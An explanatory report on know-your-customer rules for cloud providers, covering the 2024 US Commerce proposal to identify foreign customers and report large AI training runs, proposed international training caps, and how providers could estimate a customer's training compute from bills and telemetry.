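# Cloud know-your-customer rules and the detection of large AI training runs

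## Renting computing power, and two reasons to watch who rents it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a business to establish who its customers are before or while it serves them. In recent years researchers and governments have proposed similar rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, because customers can use that power to train advanced AI models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large models.

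The department wanted to stop foreign adversaries from renting American computing power for such work. Other people want to use such reports to help enforce limits on AI training. If states agreed to limit the size of the AI models that anyone may train, they would need a way to detect violations, and cloud providers are well placed to notice them. But reports designed for the first purpose may not be useful for the second, because the two require different information.

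### What a large training run takes

A training run is the computation by which an AI model learns from data. A large language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more. Training software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months.

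Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Multiplying two lists of a thousand numbers pair by pair and adding up the products takes about 2,000 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

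FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In practice chips fall short of their peak, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a chip actually achieves: an H100 that averages 990 trillion useful operations per second runs at about 50 percent. The size of a training run then follows from four quantities:

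total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

At 50 percent utilization, a single H100 would take about 16,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. Lee (2025) reports in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 90 to 100 days to train. To finish a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days, a developer would need about 58,000 H100s at 50 percent utilization, or nearly 100,000 at 30 percent. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers put them in one data center, or in a few with very fast links between them.

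US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The formula includes bit length because chips handle shorter numbers faster. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about half as many operations per second, so its TPP is about the same. Under the regulations republished by CustomsMobile, license applicants must add up the TPP of each chip in a group, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

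TPP doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. Customers who rent a thousand H100s for an hour or for a year have the same aggregate TPP, although the year allows 8,760 times as much computation. An official who has a TPP figure therefore knows how fast a customer could train, but still has to find out how long the customer trained.

### Owning, leasing and renting

Some developers train on chips that their own corporate group owns. Google and Meta, for example, run enormous fleets and assign part of them to their AI labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026. Some companies are both suppliers and developers. Google rents chips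 to Anthropic, its competitor, and rents capacity from SpaceX, which also trains its own models.

This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processors, storage and networks, and the customer runs whatever software it likes on them. Some developers take over an entire site for years. For example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user. Other customers open an account and pay for a few chips by the hour. One-year contracts are also priced per chip-hour, and the price for an H100 fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. At $2, a thousand H100s cost $48,000 a day.

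How well providers know their customers varies just as much. Amazon can hardly doubt who uses a campus that it built for one developer. But a provider may know little more about an hourly customer than a name and a payment card. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reported that American providers had no duty at the time to verify even the name before granting access to advanced AI chips. A developer that trains on its own hardware has no provider, so nobody outside the company would notice its training runs.

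### Why renting escaped export law

Export law developed around goods that cross borders, but a rented chip does not move. In October 2008 an inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, whether those controls applied to cloud computing. The inquirer added that a provider cannot see which application its customer runs.

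BIS (2009) said in an advisory opinion that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS concluded that a provider therefore need not ask about a customer's nationality. But a provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, and awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge. Sending a customer non-public software or technical instructions could also still be an export. The weapons exception probably rarely applied in practice, since a provider with no duty to ask will seldom learn enough to need a license.

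Five years later BIS considered online storefronts, where customers use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) restated the earlier position and found that this arrangement didn't export software either. It concerned software, and neither letter mentions AI. Lawyers have nonetheless read the second letter as confirming the first. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats the two together as the reason US export controls long let data centers give remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves without a license.

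For more than a decade, few people worried about this. Then, in 2022, BIS began restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Companies there could no longer receive the chips, but they could generally still use the same chip models remotely, in the United States or in any third country that needed no license to import them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes how this gap came to be called the "cloud loophole" in Washington. The same alert cautions that BIS wrote its opinions for particular facts and about the duties of providers, not as a complete set of rules for the cloud. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that depends on who uses a data center.

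When the gap was still wide open, Egan and Heim opposed closing it with a ban. They argue that a government cannot recall a chip after it is sold abroad or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut the customer off at any moment. On this view, the cloud is the better place to exercise control, provided somebody knows who the customers are.

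### A forbidden customer or a forbidden run

An official who enforces export controls wants to know whether a forbidden party has access to computing power. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule, it said the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The official must first identify the customer, and the name on the account may not be enough. A customer registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Beijing, and a reseller may stand between the provider and the real user. Egan and Heim doubt that a Chinese company's use of a few advanced chips would raise any strategic concern, so the official's second task is to estimate roughly how much hardware the customer can use. What the customer computes also matters, especially if it is military. But the inquiry ends once the official establishes that the customer is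 an American insurer with American owners.

A training cap is a limit, agreed between states, on the computation that may go into one AI model. No state has signed one, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals would make training illegal above a set level, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

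That thousandfold range makes a great difference to whoever has to monitor training runs. At 50 percent utilization, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days with about 117 H100s, which would cost some $560,000 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 117,000 chips and $560 million. Only a few companies could attempt the larger run without their banks or cloud provider noticing. Many firms and universities could afford the smaller one, and a cap at that level would forbid repeating runs that developers have already carried out. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

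A cap at any level applies to friends and rivals alike. Scher and colleagues insist on this because if only the cautious stopped, everyone else would keep racing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors must monitor every combination of chips large enough to break the limit, whoever holds it. Monitoring only the famous laboratories would miss a great deal, since most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other users, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* argues.

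An inspector enforcing a cap therefore needs to know the total FLOP used to train a model. Providers already have part of this information because they bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours can be converted into total operations. The result is only an estimate, because the conversion depends on utilization, and it covers all of a customer's computing, while the cap applies to a single model.

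A developer's bills can show far more computing than any one of its training runs used. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, by Epoch AI's median estimate. At 50 percent utilization, that many chips perform 10^27 FLOP in less than a week. An inspector who looked only at the bills would find OpenAI over the highest proposed cap every week, whether or not it was training anything. About half of its computing in 2025 went to inference (running finished models for users), and much of the rest probably went to experiments too small to matter. The inspector therefore has to learn what the computation was for, in more detail than an export official usually needs. Bills can also understate a run. If a developer splits one evenly between two providers, each provider's bills show only half of it.

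Whether a run exceeds a cap doesn't depend on the developer's nationality, but the inspector still needs to know who the developer is. The inspector uses names to identify accounts that belong to the same developer and add up their computing use, and, if there is a violation, to determine which government has to answer for it.

Some proposals avoid part of this difficulty by limiting speed as well as totals. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid computing clusters faster than 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 5,000 or 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. An inspector can enforce such a limit by counting chips, without reconstructing what they did over several months. A speed limit is also the type of cap closest to what export officials collect, since aggregate TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work.

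Egan and Heim wanted providers to report high-risk customers so that the government could enforce export controls. They also expected the same records to help the government detect sudden advances in AI and support domestic safety rules. For these purposes they proposed a threshold measured in total operations, and suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own internal computing. Only two of the eight proposals for caps include KYC checks by providers, and the draft by Scher and colleagues does not. Its omission of the checks is weak evidence against them, because the draft would put inspectors inside the data centers, where a provider's customer records would add little. Without inspectors, the records might be much more useful.

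The value of a know-your-customer rule would depend heavily on which customers it covers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers. The five developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimates (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the laboratories of Meta and SpaceX) are all American companies or belong to one.

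## The 2024 Commerce proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The proposal covered only foreign customers because it began as a measure against foreign hackers. AI was added nearly three years later. The draft that the Commerce Department published on January 29, 2024, carried out two executive orders, one from Donald Trump and one from Joe Biden.

### From hacking to AI

Trump signed the earlier order on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It was aimed at hackers abroad who rented American servers to attack American targets, then moved to other servers before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them harder to trace. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which does not mention AI, directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of any foreign person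 who opens an account. Providers would also have to keep records of payments, contact details and the IP addresses customers logged in from.

Executive Order 13984 gave the secretary of commerce 180 days to propose the rules. The department took eight months to publish an advance notice, which is a preliminary request for comments, and three years to publish a proposal.

Biden had already signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on October 30, 2023. He based it on the same emergency powers as Trump's order, according to his notice to Congress, the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). Those powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden relied on the emergency Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

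Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order directed the secretary to propose requiring providers to report any foreign person who uses their services to train a large AI model that might be able to assist cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to people who rent American computing power from foreign resellers. The worry was still that foreigners might use rented chips for hacking, in this case by training a model that would help them break into computers.

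The secretary was to decide which models were large enough to report. Until then, section 4.2(c)(iii) of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) set an interim definition. A model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a computing cluster housed in a single data center. The cluster had to have network links of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

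The roughly 50,000 H100s needed to reach that peak would pass 10^26 operations in 23 days at 50 percent utilization. But a run had to meet the conditions for both speed and total operations, and a developer could avoid the speed condition by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days without being fast enough to count. A developer could also avoid the condition by dividing the work between two data centers, if neither site met the definition alone. The threshold for total operations was also high, since a foreign customer could have carried out about 25 runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's before reaching it.

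### Who would have to comply

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, would impose duties on any "U.S. person" that offers infrastructure as a service. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers of another provider's capacity also count as providers, though they could adopt their supplier's identification program instead of writing their own.

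The proposal covers a wide range of services, including slices of a shared server, whole physical machines, free trials, proxy services, and the networks that store copies of websites close to their readers. Domain name registration is one of the few services the department left out. The proposal also sets no minimum size, so a student in Lisbon who rents a small server for a website would go through an identity check, just like a company that rents 50,000 AI chips. This makes sense for a rule against hacking, since a hacker may need only one cheap server. The threshold Egan and Heim proposed for AI would have exempted such small customers.

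The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Several companies and groups had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order, and the department agreed. The definition does cover foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of the American company. An American provider that serves Europe through a branch in Dublin therefore has to check its European customers, but it may not have to if they sign their contracts with an Irish subsidiary instead.

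The department did not address whether the Irish company could itself be a foreign reseller, which is a foreign person who holds an account with an American provider and resells the service. The company might fit that description if it sells its parent's capacity, and the parent would then have to make it check its customers after all. That would depend on how the two companies had arranged their dealings, and perhaps on whether those dealings amount to an "account". The location of the chips and the identity of the person using them would not settle the question.

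### The identification program

Each provider would write its own customer identification program (CIP), suited to its size, its services and the risks it faces. At a minimum it would collect:

- the customer's name, including any other names a business trades under
- its address, and the places from which it will use the service
- how it pays, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
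- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who substantially control it or own at least 25 percent of it.

The draft is inconsistent about who must provide the whole list of information. The preamble, which explains the legal text that follows, applies the list to all customers, including Americans. The legal text requires it only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. From other customers, providers need enough information to establish that these customers are American.

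Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. They could examine documents, use other methods, or combine the two, provided they formed a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. They would normally do this before opening the account. Each provider's program would also have to specify when to refuse a customer whose check fails, when to allow restricted use while the check continues, and when to close the account. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after a customer closes the account or last uses it.

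Once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rule no longer applies to the account. An American-owned company could therefore train a model of any size for itself without triggering a report.

The definition of a beneficial owner leaves room for evasion because it counts only individuals. For example, a Delaware company's parent might be a large Chinese corporation with thousands of shareholders, none of whom is an individual owning 25 percent. The manager who runs the Delaware company might live in California and therefore be a US person. Whether the provider has to treat this customer as foreign then depends on who exercises "substantial control", and the department was still asking for comments on what that term means. The duty to report training is broader, since it covers transactions on behalf of a foreign person. But a provider that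 had already classed the account as American would have little reason to check whether the customer was acting for one.

Every year, providers would certify to the department that they had reviewed and updated their programs. They would list their foreign resellers and state how many foreign customers they had failed to verify. They would also describe the tools they use to detect a large training run, though the department did not prescribe any. Officials could require a provider to supply a copy of its program within ten days, assess its compliance, and request an audit.

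An American provider would also be responsible for its foreign resellers. It could supply a reseller only if the reseller's identification program met the same standard, and it would have to collect the reseller's certifications and pass them on each year. If it learned that a reseller had not corrected a failure, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The department could not say how many foreign resellers exist, because only the providers know and they treat the number as a trade secret.

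Providers could apply for an exemption from most of these requirements. To get one, a provider would have to run an approved program for detecting and deterring abuse, with defined warning signs, trained staff and oversight by senior management. Helping the police with investigations and sharing data on abuse with other providers would improve its chances. An exempt provider would still have to file training reports naming the foreign customer behind a large run and the customer's owners, even though it would not have to collect those names when the customer signed up.

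### Blocking an account

Trump's order also provided for two "special measures", and the draft set out a procedure for them. Under the first, the secretary could forbid providers to open or keep accounts for foreigners in a country, or attach conditions, if a significant number of people there use American cloud services for cyberattacks or sell those services to attackers. The second is aimed at particular foreign persons with a pattern of such conduct.

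Before acting, the secretary would consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would also weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business in the country concerned. A measure would lapse after a year unless an extension was published. The start date is unclear because the preamble gives 30 days after publication, while the legal text sets a minimum of 180 days after the secretary's decision. Under either timetable, a hacker who changes servers every few days would have moved before the measure began.

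Both measures depend on evidence of cyberattacks, so training even a very large model would not be enough to justify either.

### Reporting a training run

Section 7.308 of the draft requires a provider to report when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A covered transaction is any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model of the kind Biden's order described. A transaction can be any transfer of value, even one that is only proposed, so a report could fall due before training starts.

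The Department of Commerce (2024) gave four examples of transactions that must be reported. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a reportable model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, having reason to believe that the foreign company will use them for a large training run. In the third, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, but changes made along the way make the model reportable, and the duty to report arises at that point. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign client with equipment in somebody else's building, and the duty to report falls on that company rather than the landlord.

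"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the export regulations, covering both certainty and awareness of a high probability. Officials could infer that awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing used the same standard, but the 2024 draft would have given it more force, because a provider that had described its detection tools to the department every year would find it harder to claim ignorance of a huge run on its own machines. The department also asked for suggestions of warning signs that would create a presumption that a customer was training a reportable model.

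A report would identify the customer in nearly as much detail as the identification program does: names, ultimate owners, addresses, payments and logins. For the training itself, the provider would estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and completion dates, and name the main type of AI chip. It would also describe how the trained model's weights (its adjustable numbers) are protected against theft, and list any serious security incidents of the past four years. The provider could get some of this from its own bills and equipment lists, but it would probably have to ask the customer for the rest.

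The Commerce Department defined a reportable model as one with the "technical conditions" of a powerful general-purpose model, or with other technical features of concern, that could help with cyberattacks. It would publish the conditions later, in separate notices, and revise them as technology advanced. The conditions might include a computation threshold, but the draft did not propose one, so it lacked the most important number. Commenters could not tell whether the rule would cover a few customers a year or thousands.

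### From a sign-up to a report in Washington

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian company called Meranti wants to train a language model. It rents chips in Texas through Harbour, a reseller in Singapore that has an account with an American provider. This example assumes that the rule is in force and that the interim definition from Biden's order still applies.

Before Harbour can sell anything, the American provider must ensure that Harbour has an identification program and must notify the department. When Meranti applies for an account, Harbour collects its details and learns that two founders own 40 percent each and an investment fund owns the other 20 percent. Harbour verifies the company and both founders. It does not have to identify anyone behind the fund unless one of them substantially controls Meranti.

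Harbour keeps these records. The American provider receives only Harbour's yearly certification, which describes how the program works and gives the number of customers. At this stage, neither the provider nor the US government has to know that Meranti exists.

On March 1, Meranti signs a contract for 60,000 H100s for 60 days and tells Harbour it will use them to train a language model. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $173 million. At 50 percent utilization, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, and their combined speed exceeds the threshold in the interim definition. The contract is therefore a covered transaction, so Harbour has until March 16 to report it to the American provider, which has until March 31 to forward the report to the department. If the department asks for more information, the provider has 15 days to respond.

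Training begins on March 10, so the report may reach the Commerce Department three weeks into the run. Section 7.308 does not require anyone to stop the run or wait for permission. Officials who wanted to intervene would need another legal power, such as export controls.

If Harbour files nothing and the American provider finds out, the provider must first ask Harbour for proof that it is complying or has fixed the problem. If Harbour still does not comply, the provider must suspend service to Harbour until Harbour gives adequate assurances. A provider that violates the rules can face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $346 million if based on the Meranti contract, and willful violations can lead to prison.

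If Meranti instead claims to be simulating the weather, Harbour has to report only if it is aware of a high probability that the claim is false, which depends on what a provider can observe. If Harbour discovers the truth on April 10, it has 15 days to report, until April 25. But the American provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its deadline passed on March 31, before anybody knew there was something to report. The department would presumably have fixed this in a final rule.

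### What it would cost

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of providers operating in the United States. The higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, though the department said most of them probably do not sell cloud services. The department also believed that four large providers dominated the market.

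Its cost estimates are just as far apart, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The low end comes from one of two versions of the calculation. The other version, which spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, breaks down as follows:

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
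| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Instructing foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling resellers' reports and training reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

In this model, checking one account takes a manager 20 minutes and costs $39. The low estimate assumes that 20 firms each open 100 such accounts a year, or 2,000 industry-wide. That is surely too few, since the rule covers every foreigner who tries a free server. The high estimate assumes 1,000 accounts at each of 1,837 firms, which is probably far too many for small telephone resellers and too few for the largest cloud companies. The Department of Commerce asked the public to correct these assumptions.

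The estimate for training reports is even less thorough. The department expected each report to take about 20 minutes. Its tables count managers' and lawyers' hours but omit the engineers and software needed to detect training runs. It put the government's own cost at $409,200, but its stated inputs give just over $1 million: 500 notifications, each requiring ten hours from each of two officials at $102.30 an hour. The department didn't estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked data.

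### The objections

Commerce had received twenty-one comments on its 2021 advance notice. They concerned only Trump's order, so none dealt with training reports, but they contain most of the arguments about checking customers' identities.

Some commenters on privacy wanted assurance that the rule would comply with the European Union's data protection law and California's privacy act. Others complained that the European law had already made it harder for American police to find out who owns a website, and hoped the rule would help. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to stay within these laws, and that either they do not protect the data in question or an exemption applies, though it did not say which exemption. The draft would limit access to the records to employees who need them and require providers to protect the records, for example by encryption.

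Most commenters expected compliance to be a burden, and many worried that it would be heavy. Some asked for the freedom to concentrate on risky customers, which the department largely granted by letting providers design their own programs and apply for exemptions. It also argued that many providers already collected the required information. However, commenters had said that there was no standard set of data, although providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

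Some also predicted that American providers would lose business, because foreign customers would move to providers based elsewhere if the U.S. government could cut off a whole country's accounts. The department answered that the secretary would have to consider the competitive harm before imposing a special measure. That requirement doesn't address customers who leave because they dislike the identity check itself or fear what might come later. The government would also lose information about these customers, since those who move to a wholly foreign provider never appear in an American report.

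Several commenters raised the most fundamental objection, that any rule of this kind would fail because serious hackers would lie and know how to get past identity checks. The department did not answer them directly. Its draft contains some partial remedies, such as repeated checks and records of logins, and supporters thought that broad record-keeping would still capture a large share of malicious activity. But the department also weakened the checks by dropping the records of national identification numbers that Trump's order had called for, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

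False identities are probably a smaller problem for large training runs than for hacking. A hacker who needs a server for a week can use a stolen card and a stranger's name, but a customer buying $173 million worth of computing has to sign contracts, transfer large sums and deal with the provider's staff for months. Such a customer would be more likely to use a real company that conceals its true owners, so the definition of a beneficial owner matters more for AI than a passport check.

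The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded to the draft in April 2024 with *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but thought several deficiencies would make the proposed measures ineffective.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, but Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order that day, which removed the instructions to require training reports and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers' customers.

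Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, appears to be still in force. The president must renew the underlying emergency each year, and the March 2026 renewal notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists the order among the steps taken to address that emergency. The only revocation the notice records is that of Biden's order. A cybersecurity order that Trump signed in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) amended other orders in the series but not Executive Order 13984.

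The Secretary of Commerce therefore still has instructions to propose identity checks for foreign customers and a procedure for blocking hackers' accounts. The training report has a weaker legal basis. The department could argue that knowing who trains models for hacking serves the purpose of the 2021 order, which authorizes whatever rules are necessary to carry it out. Providers could reply that the order covers identities, records and account restrictions, and that adding AI training required a second order.

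The department does not seem to have finalized any part of the proposal. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an automated index of federal rules, lists no corresponding final rule. That is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with BIS's decision in November 2026 to address the cloud through export controls instead. It is less certain whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal, though it was most likely still pending in December 2026. A pending proposal has no legal force, so no provider has had to file a training report under it.

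## How a cloud provider could tell that a customer is training a large model

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report large training runs, but it left them to work out how to detect those runs. Egan and Heim had published a design for customer checks in October 2023, three months before the proposal. They then joined a larger group that studied what providers can learn about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that a provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and estimate how much computation the work takes. An inspector enforcing a training cap would need both facts. Tests in 2026 support the claim that providers can recognize ordinary training, but reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, makes training harder to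 recognize.

### The 2023 design

Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers who buy a great deal of computing. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and reasoned that anyone who can spend that much can also afford the paperwork. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold at the time. The government would review it regularly with the industry, and might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

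Under this design, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider cuts off access. Egan and Heim expected that few customers would reach it unexpectedly, because a customer who needs thousands of chips usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with the provider's sales staff. They also expected most customers to use far less or far more than the threshold. That is plausible while the threshold stays close to the largest models of the day. If the government left the threshold at GPT-4's level, more customers would reach it every year.

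The checks are stricter than those in the 2024 proposal. A company would have to supply its proof of incorporation, tax number, and lists of its directors and board members. For its key staff and beneficial owners, it would also give dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, which the Commerce Department later left out of its own draft. The provider would verify these details against government registries. The customer would also say in general terms what it wanted the computing for, and the provider would monitor whether its usage matched. For example, a customer that said it would run a finished model should not show the usage pattern of a training run.

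Providers would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The suggested warning signs include:

- a place on the Entity List, where the Commerce Department names foreign parties it considers a risk to national security
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- money of unclear origin
- large amounts of data going to or from a country of concern
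- a request for much more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models

Only the last of these relates to the size of a training run. The profile is therefore better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a training cap, which would apply to respectable companies too.

Providers would also look for multiple accounts that belong to one customer, and share information to add up what a developer buys from different companies. US antitrust law may restrict this sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance, noting that the antitrust authorities had already approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats. Two companies can use a technique called private set intersection to find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

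A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could carry out spot checks, fine providers, and order them to pause a customer's service. Egan and Heim also suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations, as the United States does in finance.

Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, who would protect models against theft, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to supply computing power for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The 2024 proposal included no such measure. Heim and colleagues also wanted checks on American developers of the most advanced models, because a dangerous model could just as well come from one of them.

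### What a provider sees

To find out what providers know, Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and public documents and conducted six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Their findings come to roughly this:

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, internet addresses | Yes |
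| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Activity of the whole cluster | Power drawn, traffic between servers | Yes |
| Activity of each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, settings of the model | No |

A provider has to know how many chips a customer wants and how to connect them, so it can learn a good deal from the order alone. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. Heim and colleagues expected that during a large training run of 2024, the chips would be busy at a fairly constant level for weeks. They also expected traffic between the chips to follow regular patterns that depend on how the developer had divided the work, and little data to pass to or from the internet.

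How closely a provider can monitor a customer depends on the type of rental. In many rentals, the provider runs software underneath the customer's own and can use it to read how hard each chip is working. Other customers rent "bare metal", whole machines on which they control all the software. The provider still runs the network and can measure the traffic between these machines and the electricity they draw.

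Providers normally don't see a customer's data, model or purpose. They promise not to look at customers' data without permission, unless they must to keep the system running or obey the law. Some chips, including the H100, also have a protected area where customers can hide code and data even from the machine's owner. A provider may therefore know that 25,000 chips have been busy for four months without knowing whether they produced a chatbot or a model of protein structures.

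Heim and colleagues hoped that the protected area could eventually help to answer such questions by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as how much computation a run took, without disclosing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. If the hardware also authenticated the readings, a regulator could be more confident that they came from those chips. Until such tools are ready, providers have to rely on the outward signs.

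### From chip-hours to operations

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 H100s for 120 days. The bill shows 25,000 × 120 × 24, or 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 each. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the provider assumes 40 percent utilization, the calculation is:

72,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

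The result is just above the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. But the bill establishes only the hours and the type of chip. The provider has to estimate the utilization, and it may not know which number format the customer used. With 8-bit numbers, the chip's peak is about twice as high. The same 72 million chip-hours could therefore represent any of these totals:

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
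|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 30 percent | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 40 percent | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest. Experts' examples differ less, but still noticeably. Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10^26 threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, this run would total 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold.

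A provider can narrow the range with measurements. If it has access to the server's software, it can read counters that record how many instructions the chips have carried out. Otherwise, it can estimate computation from electricity use, although power does not rise in proportion to computation. Heim and colleagues call an estimate from the bill "theoretical" and one from such measurements "empirical". They recommend recording the speed of computation as well as the total, since a developer may split a model's training between providers.

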